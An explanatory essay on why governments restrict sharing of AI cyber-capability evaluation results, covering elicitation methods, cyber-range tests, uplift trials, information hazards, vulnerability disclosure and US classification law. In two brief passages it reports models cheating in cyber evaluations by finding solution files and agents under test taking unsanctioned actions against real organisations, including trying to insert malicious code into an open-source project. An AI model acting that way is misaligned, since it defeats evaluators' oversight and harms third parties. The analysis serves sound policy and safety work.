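# National security restrictions on sharing AI evaluation results

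## What does a government learn when it tests a model for cyberattack ability?

Several governments now test advanced AI models for abilities that criminals or hostile states could use, above all the ability to break into computer systems. They publish some results, share others with chosen partners and keep the rest to themselves. Sometimes a government formally classifies a result, restricting it to people with security clearance because disclosure could damage national security. In other cases, an official simply decides not to share it.

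These choices affect other countries because few of them can examine the strongest models themselves. When a testing body withholds a result, there may be nobody else who can produce it. *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a Paris Peace Forum white paper based on consultations with researchers and funders in ten countries, described most governments as doubly exposed. Their infrastructure faces threats from technology developed abroad, and they depend on the goodwill of its developers to understand those threats.

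### Capability and uplift

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, rather than what its developer allows it to do. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a basic format for cyber testing, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Commercial models have safeguards, which are technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from them. With the safeguards on, test results reflect both the model's ability and its refusals, so testers who want to measure ability alone need a version with reduced safeguards.

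Asking a model a plain question brings out only part of what it can do. Testers use prompts, tools and computing power to bring out the rest, a process they call elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the usual techniques: prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several candidate answers, and a "scaffold", a program that lets the model act, look at the outcome and act again. According to research UK AISI draws on, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A score therefore depends on the set-up and the resources used as well as the model. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers used too few resources, and somebody who sees only the score can't tell which.

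Cyber uplift, by contrast, is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without it. The simplest measure is the success rate of people who have the model minus that of similar people who don't. A capability evaluation measures neither rate, since it usually has no human participants. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) noted in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* that existing capture-the-flag evaluations had studied AI in isolation from human players. A model can score high and provide little uplift if it solves tasks the attacker could have managed with a search engine. It can also score zero on a task and still provide uplift by getting a beginner through the first stage.

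UK AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure directly how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to leading models of 2025 and half worked without AI. On the easiest of three simulated attack chains, AI access raised the completion rate of novices by 18 percentage points and that of technically trained participants by 5. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains with or without AI, and most of the estimated effects of AI access were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. The trial measured the models with their safeguards in place, and half of the participants with AI access ran into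 refusals.

The result was soon out of date. In June 2026 Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that lets a model write and run code by itself. Using models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge. They concluded that anyone able to install the program could now carry out attacks that were beyond most people in the trial. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the program's performance, and nobody had compared novices using the program with novices working without it.

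Competitions are a cheaper way to compare people working with and without AI. *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, from Help Net Security, describes a 72-hour contest in which AI-assisted teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than human-only teams. But the teams chose whether to use AI, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the two groups.

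### Who does the testing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has evaluated frontier models (the most capable of their time) since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence.

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to have their models evaluated before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done earlier. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *US government now has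 pre-release access to AI models*, and developers were giving it versions with reduced guardrails. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. In June 2026, an executive order gave the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, its own classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities.

Continental Europe started later. France launched its institute, INESIA, in January 2025, and Germany's National Security Council approved one in June 2026, according to the Paris Peace Forum. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models across the EU. The EU's Code of Practice for developers of these models requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity.

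Developers also test their own models. *Cyber competitions* describes Anthropic's use of public benchmarks, custom benchmarks and contests against human teams. UK AISI argued in 2024 that independent tests complement this work because they can give a fuller picture of capabilities and safeguards than a developer's own tests. Private firms contribute to testing too. Irregular builds cyber evaluations and has worked with UK AISI on the effect of larger test budgets. The SpecterOps page *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes UK AISI thanking the firm for designing and building the institute's simulated networks. A government's finding may therefore depend on one company's model and another company's test environment, and each company may have its own reasons to object to disclosure.

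### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI's best-known cyber test is "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network that experts build for practice attacks. It has about 20 machines across 4 subnets. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 dependent steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into 9 milestones and gives the final objective as removing sensitive data from a protected internal database.

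The chain is this long because single challenges test skills one at a time. Irregular observed in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own errors. The International AI Safety Report 2026 still held that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" (quoted in TechInformed, *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*).

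In April 2026 UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about a model Anthropic had announced that month. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May UK AISI reported on a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer checkpoint finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had failed to do.

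Three successes in ten attempts and six in ten are not enough on their own to establish that the newer checkpoint was better. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11% to 60% for the first result and from 31% to 83% for the second. The results on the second cyber range make the improvement more believable. Because the product name stayed the same throughout, a finding about "Mythos Preview" is hard to use without the version and date.

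UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the range. Such figures vary in reliability. In a separate suite of narrower tasks, UK AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, which it said could be too high or too low. The limit on tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, matters at least as much. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still climbing at that limit, so the score is better read as a minimum measure of the model's ability.

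The result may not carry over to real networks, because the range had no defenders or defensive tools and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given network access, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In April the model failed on "Cooling Tower", a range about industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Outsiders continued to disagree about how significant the results were. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, gathered the public evidence and noted the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed its launch.

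### The layers of a finding

UK AISI's conclusion about weakly defended companies is a headline judgement that a minister can act on without any numbers. The score, 3 of 10, gives more detail, and the task-level results show where the attempts stop. In July 2026, UK AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the same range and then stalled. A defender would want to know why, but UK AISI cautioned that the performance curve can't show whether a model lacks hacking skill or can't sustain a long plan.

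Transcripts can help with such questions because they record what the model read, wrote and did during the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls summary statistics insufficient on their own and tells evaluators to keep full logs. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. One reason to keep logs is that a model may cheat, for example by finding a solution file left in the test environment. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Another institute needs the transcripts to check a score, but the transcript of a successful run is also a step-by-step record of an attack.

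A second laboratory needs the elicitation method and the test environment to repeat the work, but publishing either carries risks. Attackers can use a good elicitation method as well as evaluators can. A model that has trained on the contents of a test may score higher than its ability justifies, so the International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private. Details of the environment can also reveal weaknesses in the tester's own security. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents under cyber test had taken 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project, which a human maintainer rejected. By October, UK AISI had changed the security of its test environment and said that more work remained.

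Some tests find flaws in software that people actually use. An unpatched vulnerability, a flaw with no fix yet, becomes dangerous as soon as someone else learns of it, unlike the harmless weaknesses deliberately built into a range. According to the Paris Peace Forum, Claude Mythos found more than a thousand serious vulnerabilities in everyday software in under a month, including some that had gone unnoticed for over twenty years. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how UK AISI used models to look for faults in its own cloud systems. A list of faults from such a search is sensitive whatever the model's score.

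The last kind of finding is weaknesses in the model's safeguards. The developer needs the details to fix them, but until it does, the same details would help users get past the controls on the public version.

| Layer | What a defender learns | What another government learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline judgement | Whether to bring forward patching and monitoring | Whether the model deserves urgent attention | That the model is worth trying |
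| Score | How fast the threat is growing, if the test is repeated | How the model ranks, if the set-ups are comparable | Rough odds against an undefended network |
| Task-level results | At which stages attacks still fail | Which abilities to test for at home | Which stages to leave to the model |
| Transcripts | What an AI-run intrusion looks like from inside | Whether the score is genuine | A worked example of an attack |
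| Elicitation method | How much skill and money an attacker needs | How to repeat the test | How to get more out of the same model |
| Test environment | Little, unless its own network is similar | The means to test other models the same way | A practice ground, and perhaps gaps in the tester's security |
| Real vulnerabilities | What to fix first | Which of its systems are exposed, and a possible tool for its own spies | A way in, until users install a fix |
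| Safeguard weaknesses | What the developer must repair | How far to rely on the developer's controls | How to get help that the public version should refuse |

Information in one row can reveal information in another. For example, a score means little without its token budget, and readers can use the budget to estimate the price of an attempt. By UK AISI's figures, a full 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85.

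## Why would a government keep a cyber evaluation result secret?

A government might keep a result secret for seven main reasons. Publishing it could point attackers to methods that work, give them elicitation techniques, expose unfixed flaws, reveal the state's own hacking tools, inform rival states, spoil the test for later use, or break a promise to the developer that supplied the model. These reasons apply to different parts of a finding and stop applying at different times, so a government with a good reason to withhold a transcript may have none to withhold the score.

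### Directing attackers to what works

The philosophy paper *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Three of the types it lists apply to cyber results. A data hazard consists of specific details, such as a weapon blueprint or the transcript of a successful attack. An idea hazard can arise without details, because a capable person may need only to know that something is possible. News that a model has taken over a simulated company network without human help is an example. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because attackers must search through countless ways to do harm, and anyone who points out the most promising ones shortens the search.

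Thurnherr (2025) argued in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that leaked evaluation results from AI institutes could guide malicious actors towards research directions they wouldn't otherwise have thought promising.

This argument is strong for transcripts and task-level results but much weaker for scores. If the model is public, attackers can try it themselves, as cheaply as Sperisen and colleagues did, so hiding its score helps defenders very little. Attackers can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it, but a high score could make it a more attractive target. Thurnherr noted that estimates of misuse risk might give someone an incentive to seek unauthorised access.

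Defenders need the same facts as attackers, often earlier. An attacker can learn what a model does well by trial and error, but a hospital has to budget for faster updates before anyone attacks it. In June 2026 more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the US government objecting to a directive that restricted Anthropic's newest models, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). They warned against taking the best defensive tools away "without a good reason" while adversaries were advancing. Their letter was about access to models rather than evaluation results, and many of them used such models in their own work. They also described the Mythos models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good. If that is right, keeping Mythos' abilities secret protects less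 than it seems to, because attackers can get similar help elsewhere.

Concealment can also attract attention. Bostrom pointed out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. An institute that usually publishes its scores runs the same risk if it withholds them for one model. Bostrom did not try to weigh information hazards against the benefits of information, so a government can use his list to see what could go wrong, but not to decide whether to publish.

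### Teaching elicitation techniques

Elicitation techniques that work for testers would also work for an attacker with the same model, and even a very simple one can make a difference. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that telling language models to "think step by step" improved their performance on many tasks, and that some reasoning models now have this built into their standing instructions.

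*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more of those capabilities "could be sensitive to share". The two are hard to separate in cyber testing, because a good capability evaluation needs those elicitation methods.

This is a reason to withhold the elicitation method and the transcripts, which show the method in use, but not the score or the headline judgement. However, withholding the method makes the score harder for another institute to interpret.

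How much a government has to protect depends on the model. UK AISI has already published a list of the usual elicitation techniques, so only the particular combination and its tuning are secret. When plain prompts are enough, as they were for Sperisen and colleagues, there is hardly any method to keep secret. Elicitation methods matter most for tasks that the best models can barely do, and they lose value when a later model can do the same tasks without help.

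### Exposing flaws that nobody has fixed

Publishing a result can expose unpatched vulnerabilities in real software, which is the clearest of the seven reasons for secrecy. It is also one of the narrowest, because it only justifies withholding the vulnerabilities themselves and the parts of a transcript that show them. A government can still publish its headline judgement, and usually the score, provided neither identifies the affected product.

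The number of software flaws found by AI models has grown quickly. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank analysis, dates the first discovery of an unknown vulnerability by an AI model to 2024. Reports through most of 2025 counted such discoveries in single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500 in open-source software, and Anthropic then reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious ones.

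Some of the flaws are in governments' own systems. In June 2026 an anonymous US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a test with intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner had earlier told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). The official's account was much weaker, since finding a vulnerability within hours doesn't mean the model could exploit it in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

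A government has few, if any, better reasons for secrecy than a list of weaknesses in classified networks. But the silence about the test left the public with two incompatible accounts of it. The NSA could probably have said which was right without revealing any of the weaknesses.

A government can tell the vendor about a flaw without telling the public. If the vendor never learns of it, anyone who finds the flaw can exploit it, including foreign intelligence services that run their own models. Even so, states have kept some flaws for their own use since long before AI could find them.

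### How the United States decides whether to keep a flaw

The US procedure is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests at stake in a decision. The Obama administration set it up, and the Trump administration published its charter in November 2017. According to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017), a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked top-secret NSA attack tools the year before, and technology experts were pressing the government to say how it handled the flaws it discovered.

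The charter, issued by the United States Government (2017), makes disclosure the default unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. The process has four main steps:

1. An agency that learns of a new and publicly unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to say whether they have an interest in the case.
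3. The interested agencies discuss it, and a board of representatives from across the government decides, by vote if its members can't agree. The intelligence and defence agencies have seats, as do the departments of the Treasury, State, Commerce and Homeland Security. An agency that disagrees can take the case higher.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government informs the vendor, within seven business days where possible. If it chooses to keep the flaw, it must reconsider every year.

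The board's defensive considerations are how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations, and the risk that disclosure would reveal how the government works. It also considers the effects on companies and on relations with other countries. As intermediate options, the government can publish advice that reduces the danger without describing the flaw, restrict its own use of the flaw, or tell allies in secret.

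Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws secret when the charter came out. *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017) quotes him as saying that the government could use them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked." This argument is serious because disclosing a flaw that gives access to a hostile service's network ends that access and may deprive the state of its only warning of an attack. But it assumes that the state can keep its secrets, and the NSA had just failed to do so. The Washington Times (2017) reported that attackers had used the lost classified tools in wide-scale attacks in the United States and abroad.

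AI further weakens the assumption that nobody else will find a given flaw. If several countries and companies run similar models over the same software, somebody else is more likely to find it, and the expected period of exclusive use gets shorter. Volume is also a problem, because a test that found a thousand serious flaws in a month would send the agencies almost 50 cases every working day, each needing a judgement about products, users and intelligence value.

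In June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its job is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and help distribute fixes. The order doesn't specify how the clearinghouse should relate to the equities process. There may also be a gap between the two, because under the 2017 charter, agreements with private or foreign partners can take a flaw out of the normal equities process, and governments often test unreleased models under nondisclosure agreements.

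The equities process covers flaws in information systems. A way around a model's safeguards might count as one, but a score, a transcript or an elicitation method doesn't. For most parts of a cyber evaluation, then, the process's charter is at best a template for how the government could decide on disclosure.

### Revealing the state's own hacking tools

A government with experienced hackers can build harder and more realistic tests than a civilian laboratory. It may copy a technique its own services use, or include defences its spies have found in foreign networks. It may also set the pass mark by what its own operators can do. An outsider who saw the test could infer the state's methods or what it knows about an adversary. Tests of defences raise a similar concern. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a study estimating the danger AI attacks pose to a country's digital infrastructure,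 which might require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

Protecting secret techniques is mainly a reason to withhold the test environment, the task-level results and the threshold for concern. The overall judgement reveals little unless the reader also knows which secret technique the model had to reproduce. A state can avoid much of the problem by testing with publicly known techniques, as UK AISI does when it publishes results from cyber ranges built by outside experts. But it then loses information about the rarest and most advanced attacks, which its security services may care about most.

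Outsiders can't easily check whether this reason applies, because the evidence for it is secret, so it matters who decides. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA director determines which models pass the threshold in a classified cyber benchmark, after consulting other officials. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency had taken a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme.

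The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has an interest in the outcome. It benefits when a flaw it can exploit stays unpatched and when it learns before others what a new model can do, and it may want to use the model itself. None of this shows that the agency has misused a result, but outsiders can't rule that out from the record. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* criticised both the secrecy of the benchmark and the NSA director's final say. A similar conflict of interest exists in Britain, where the National Cyber Security Centre, which works with UK AISI, is part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency.

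There is still a good argument for giving such an agency the job. People who carry out advanced attacks are best placed to judge whether a model's attack is advanced, and the agency already has cleared staff and secure computers. A columnist in Semafor's *View* thought the secrecy around the US testing framework did not inspire confidence, but added that a state would want to keep offensive and defensive cyber advantages private anyway.

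The equities process handles the same conflict by giving a vote both to agencies that want a flaw fixed and to those that want to use it. The 2026 order requires consultation but does not provide for a vote. When the order came out, IAPS researcher Brianna Rosen wrote that confidence in the process would depend on balancing transparency and congressional oversight against national security. A committee of legislators with clearance could examine a disputed threshold without making it public.

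### Informing rivals

If a government publishes how its country's best unreleased model performs on each stage of an attack, a rival state can learn where it leads, where it lags and by how much, and which stages to work on. According to Bucknall and colleagues, a quantitative test of a dangerous capability could also guide an actor trying to build a system with that capability. Without a good test, a developer can't easily tell whether a change to its model has improved hacking ability or only made the model sound more confident.

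The sensitive parts of an evaluation are the score, the task-level results and the test environment, which a rival could use to measure its own progress. Thurnherr judged results less risky to share after a model's release than before it, when a leak could reach economic and geopolitical competitors. Once the model is on sale, a rival can usually buy access and run its own tests, though not on the version with reduced safeguards.

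The defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) already publicly ranks US and Chinese models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company sells cyber services and benefits if the threat looks large, so its ranking is weak evidence about which models are best. But it shows that rivals can get a ranking of released models even if a government withholds its own.

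A secret about what the best model can do is useful only until rivals catch up. Johnson (2026) reported in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers are increasingly worried about cheaper models. *Beyond Model Restrictions*, from Aspen Digital, calls the gap to closed models narrow and reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, to find new vulnerabilities. UK AISI's results seem more mixed, since GLM-5.2 kept up with the five-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 only on the early steps of the 32-step range. So the secret might stay useful for some months for the early stages of an attack and longer for the late ones.

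Bostrom suggested that in military research, a state might be unable to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level, so a larger lead would leak faster. He offered this as a possibility and gave no data. If this also holds for AI, secrecy would protect a very large lead for less time than its holder expects.

### Spoiling the test

Once a published test gets into training data, the government can no longer rely on it to measure progress. A good cyber range takes experts a long time to build, so the test is hard to replace.

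The risk that published tests will end up in training data is a reason to withhold the test environment, the tasks and any transcript that shows how to solve them, but not the score. It is hardly a national security reason, since the designers of a mathematics exam for AI models have the same problem. It also doesn't justify refusing to share the tasks with a partner institute that keeps them on a secure computer, unless the government doubts the partner's security. Bucknall and colleagues pointed to early demonstrations of secure test environments that keep the test data private while others take part in the evaluation.

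Keeping a test secret also has drawbacks. If nobody outside the institute can examine the tasks, errors in them may go unnoticed, and so may shortcuts that let a model pass without the skill being tested. The cheating that UK AISI found in its own evaluations suggests that outside review would be useful. When an institute replaces old tasks, it can publish them so that outsiders can check how good the test was.

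### Breaking a promise to the developer

In many countries, a developer can choose whether to give the government a model before release, and it might agree only if the government promises confidentiality. The US order of June 2026 provides for voluntary access of up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners, under terms that include nondisclosure and intellectual property protection. Thurnherr warned that an institute that shared such information too widely could lose companies' trust. Companies might then withhold information that the institute has no power to demand.

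A promise of secrecy can cover every part of a finding, including the headline judgement and even the fact that a test took place. Keeping an unrepaired safeguard weakness secret protects the public, while keeping a poor score secret mainly protects sales. In Bostrom's terms, disclosing the weakness is an enemy hazard and disclosing the score is a competitiveness hazard, in which a competitor gains from the information without intending harm. If a government labels both as national security, readers cannot tell which one it is withholding.

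Developers' own policies leave them much of the discretion over what to disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a policy in which the developer promises to tell governments about models posing a serious unmitigated risk, subject to confidentiality and "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". It scored the commitment at 50%, partly because the developer still decides what to include. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that disclosing internal evaluation results helps outside evaluators check a company's safety claims, but adds work for the company and increases the risk of leaks.

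The terms of the promise can be negotiated. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposed rules for independent evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. The developer would see a report before publication and have a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control, so the developer couldn't cut a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and they would tell readers whether the cuts affected the conclusions. A government institute could ask for similar terms. Its bargaining position depends on the law. Thurnherr expected developers' goodwill to matter less if institutes gained stronger powers to compel disclosure.

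### Hiding error or embarrassment

A government can also cite any of these seven reasons to hide its real one. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days looking for weaknesses in several AI systems, in an exercise run under a programme of the US standards agency NIST. The agency never published the finished report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that, according to several people who spoke to the magazine *WIRED*, officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. This explanation is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, so it may be wrong. NIST declined to comment, so readers had no official reason to compare it with.

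Officials sometimes withhold information without claiming that the law requires it. The White House decided not to publish its framework for testing models, although the order behind it had classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The Semafor columnist suspected there was not much to hide yet because the science of testing was too immature. If so, secrecy would hide how little the government knew, which is information the public could use.

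*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a procedure for research groups that withhold work as hazardous. A committee with an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert would approve each restriction. A public log would list the kinds of material withheld, who signed each decision and when it is due for review, and outsiders could contest the decision. Without such a procedure, the paper warns, groups could use the exception for hazardous information as a pretext for selective openness.

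Governments could adopt much of this for evaluations. An entry such as "transcripts withheld because of unpatched flaws, review in 90 days" would help an attacker very little, and it would commit officials to a reason that later events could show to be wrong. But if a test's existence is itself secret, an oversight committee would have to read the log in private.

### How many partners can keep a secret?

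A government that won't publish a finding can still share it with selected partners, but each additional recipient is another place it could leak from. A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much the number of recipients matters.

Suppose each recipient of a finding independently has a 2% chance of leaking it. The chance that ten recipients all keep it secret is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. If one of the ten has a 20% chance of leaking instead, the chance of at least one leak rises to 1 − (0.98^9 × 0.80), or about 33%.

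| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak | Total divided by number of recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with a 2% risk | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 with a 2% risk each | 18.3% | 1.8% |
| 20 with a 2% risk each | 33.2% | 1.7% |
| 9 with a 2% risk and 1 with a 20% risk | 33.3% | 3.3% |

The total risk of a leak rises with every recipient, but the average risk per member falls slightly as equally trustworthy members join. If each has a 2% chance of leaking, the tenth adds only about 1.7 percentage points, because in some of the cases where it leaks, another member already has. If a finding was worth sharing with the first partner at that risk, it is also worth sharing with an equally trustworthy tenth who would benefit as much.

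It matters how far each partner can be trusted. Adding a partner with a 20% risk to a group of nine raises the total risk by about 17 points, ten times as much as adding another 2% partner and as much as doubling the group from ten reliable members to twenty. To be worth including, that partner would have to bring about ten times the benefit of a 2% partner. Benefits also differ, because an institute with its own testers can use a transcript to check the score, while a government without any may need only the headline judgement. The fifth laboratory to check the same transcript will probably find less than the first did.

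The assumption of independence could be wrong in a way that favours small groups. A larger group may attract more spies, and its members may take less care because nobody could trace a leak to them. If each member's risk doubled to 4% in a group of ten, the total risk would be about 34% instead of 18%. A government that limits a group because of its size is relying on some such effect and should say so.

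The risk of a damaging leak also depends on how long the finding must stay secret. If the 2% is each recipient's yearly risk, and the finding stops being sensitive after three months because the vendor has fixed the flaw or the model has gone on sale, the total risk across ten recipients is only about 5%.

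## What legal powers let a state refuse to share?

No general rule of international law requires a government to share its test results with another, so a state needs no special power to refuse a foreign request. It does need domestic powers to stop its officials and companies from passing on a finding, and to refuse requests for it from the public. It also needs an exception in any treaty that would otherwise require disclosure.

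Classification bars officials from sharing a finding with anyone who lacks clearance. A freedom-of-information exemption usually allows an agency to refuse a request, but the agency may still choose to publish. Export controls bar companies and individuals from sending certain technical information abroad without a licence.

### What the United States can classify

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the US rules. It was still in force in August 2026, when the head of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification, issued new appeal procedures, as described in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. An official may classify information only if it meets four conditions:

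1. The official holds "original classification authority", which comes from the president or by written delegation.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it or controls it.
3. The information fits one of eight categories. They include intelligence methods, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure.
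4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Information is classified Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause "damage" to national security, Secret if "serious damage" and Top Secret if "exceptionally grave damage". National security here means defence or foreign relations, so harm to relations with an ally counts too.

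Most cyber evaluations would easily fit one of the categories. The damage test is harder to meet, at least for some parts of a finding. An official can describe the damage from releasing a transcript of a working attack on an unpatched product, but would struggle to describe damage from releasing the score of a model already on sale. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, the order requires the official to leave it unclassified.

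The order also discourages classifying a whole report because of a few sensitive pages. Agencies must mark which portions are classified and, where practicable, put a small classified portion in a separate addendum. But they can classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something sensitive. For example, twenty scores that could each be published might together show which defences the government had been testing against.

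An official must also set a date or event for declassification. The default is ten years if the official can't determine an earlier date, and it can be extended to 25. For most AI results, an event such as the vendor's fix or the model's public release would suit better than ten years.

The order bans classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. That would rule out classifying a poor score merely to protect a developer's sales. But the ban applies only to classification, so an agency can leave an unclassified report unpublished, as NIST did with the report on its 2024 exercise, without breaching it.

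The ban is also hard for outsiders to enforce. People with authorised access can challenge a classification and appeal to a panel of senior officials, but the order creates no right to sue. An agency can also classify information after somebody has requested it, but only document by document, and its head, deputy head or senior classification official must take part in or direct the decision.

### Why a developer's own results are different

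When a developer tests its own model with its own staff and methods, the result normally fails the second condition, however dangerous it is, because the government didn't produce or commission it and doesn't own or control it. This changes when an agency runs the test or pays somebody else to run it.

| How the result arose | Can the US government classify it? | What else can restrict it? |
|---|---|---|
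| A developer tests its own model independently | Normally no | Export controls and the developer's own policies |
| The developer gives the government a copy | The government can classify its own analysis, but gains no general power over the developer's original | Confidentiality terms |
| A contractor tests the model for an agency | Yes, if the result meets the other conditions | The contract |
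| An agency tests the developer's model | Yes, if the result meets the other conditions | The testing agreement |
| A foreign government supplies the result in confidence | Yes, and the order presumes that disclosure would cause damage | The supplier's conditions |

The developer's ownership of the model doesn't prevent the government from classifying a result that the government produced. The company may then be barred from reading a finding about its own product unless it has cleared staff with a need to know. If the company later gets the same score in an independent test, the order provides no obvious basis for classifying that second result.

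Anyone who summarises or restates classified information must carry over its markings, so if a company uses a classified test, any result that reveals the test's contents is also classified. The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 could therefore give the government control over more results than ordinary testing would.

Nuclear information is an exception to the ownership rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts data about the design of nuclear weapons regardless of who produced it, and Executive Order 13526 does not override that Act. If a model produced such data in a test, its developer could face restrictions even if the developer had never worked with the government. No comparable US statute automatically restricts private findings about cyberattacks or biology.

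Agencies can also restrict some unclassified results. Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance* describes "controlled unclassified information" as unclassified material that needs protection and is held by the government or created on its behalf. A contractor's test logs could fall into this category. Under guidance issued in September 2026, agencies are to name a date or event when the controls end. The label alone isn't grounds for refusing a freedom-of-information request, but the Pentagon has proposed legislation that would let the defence secretary withhold such information, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

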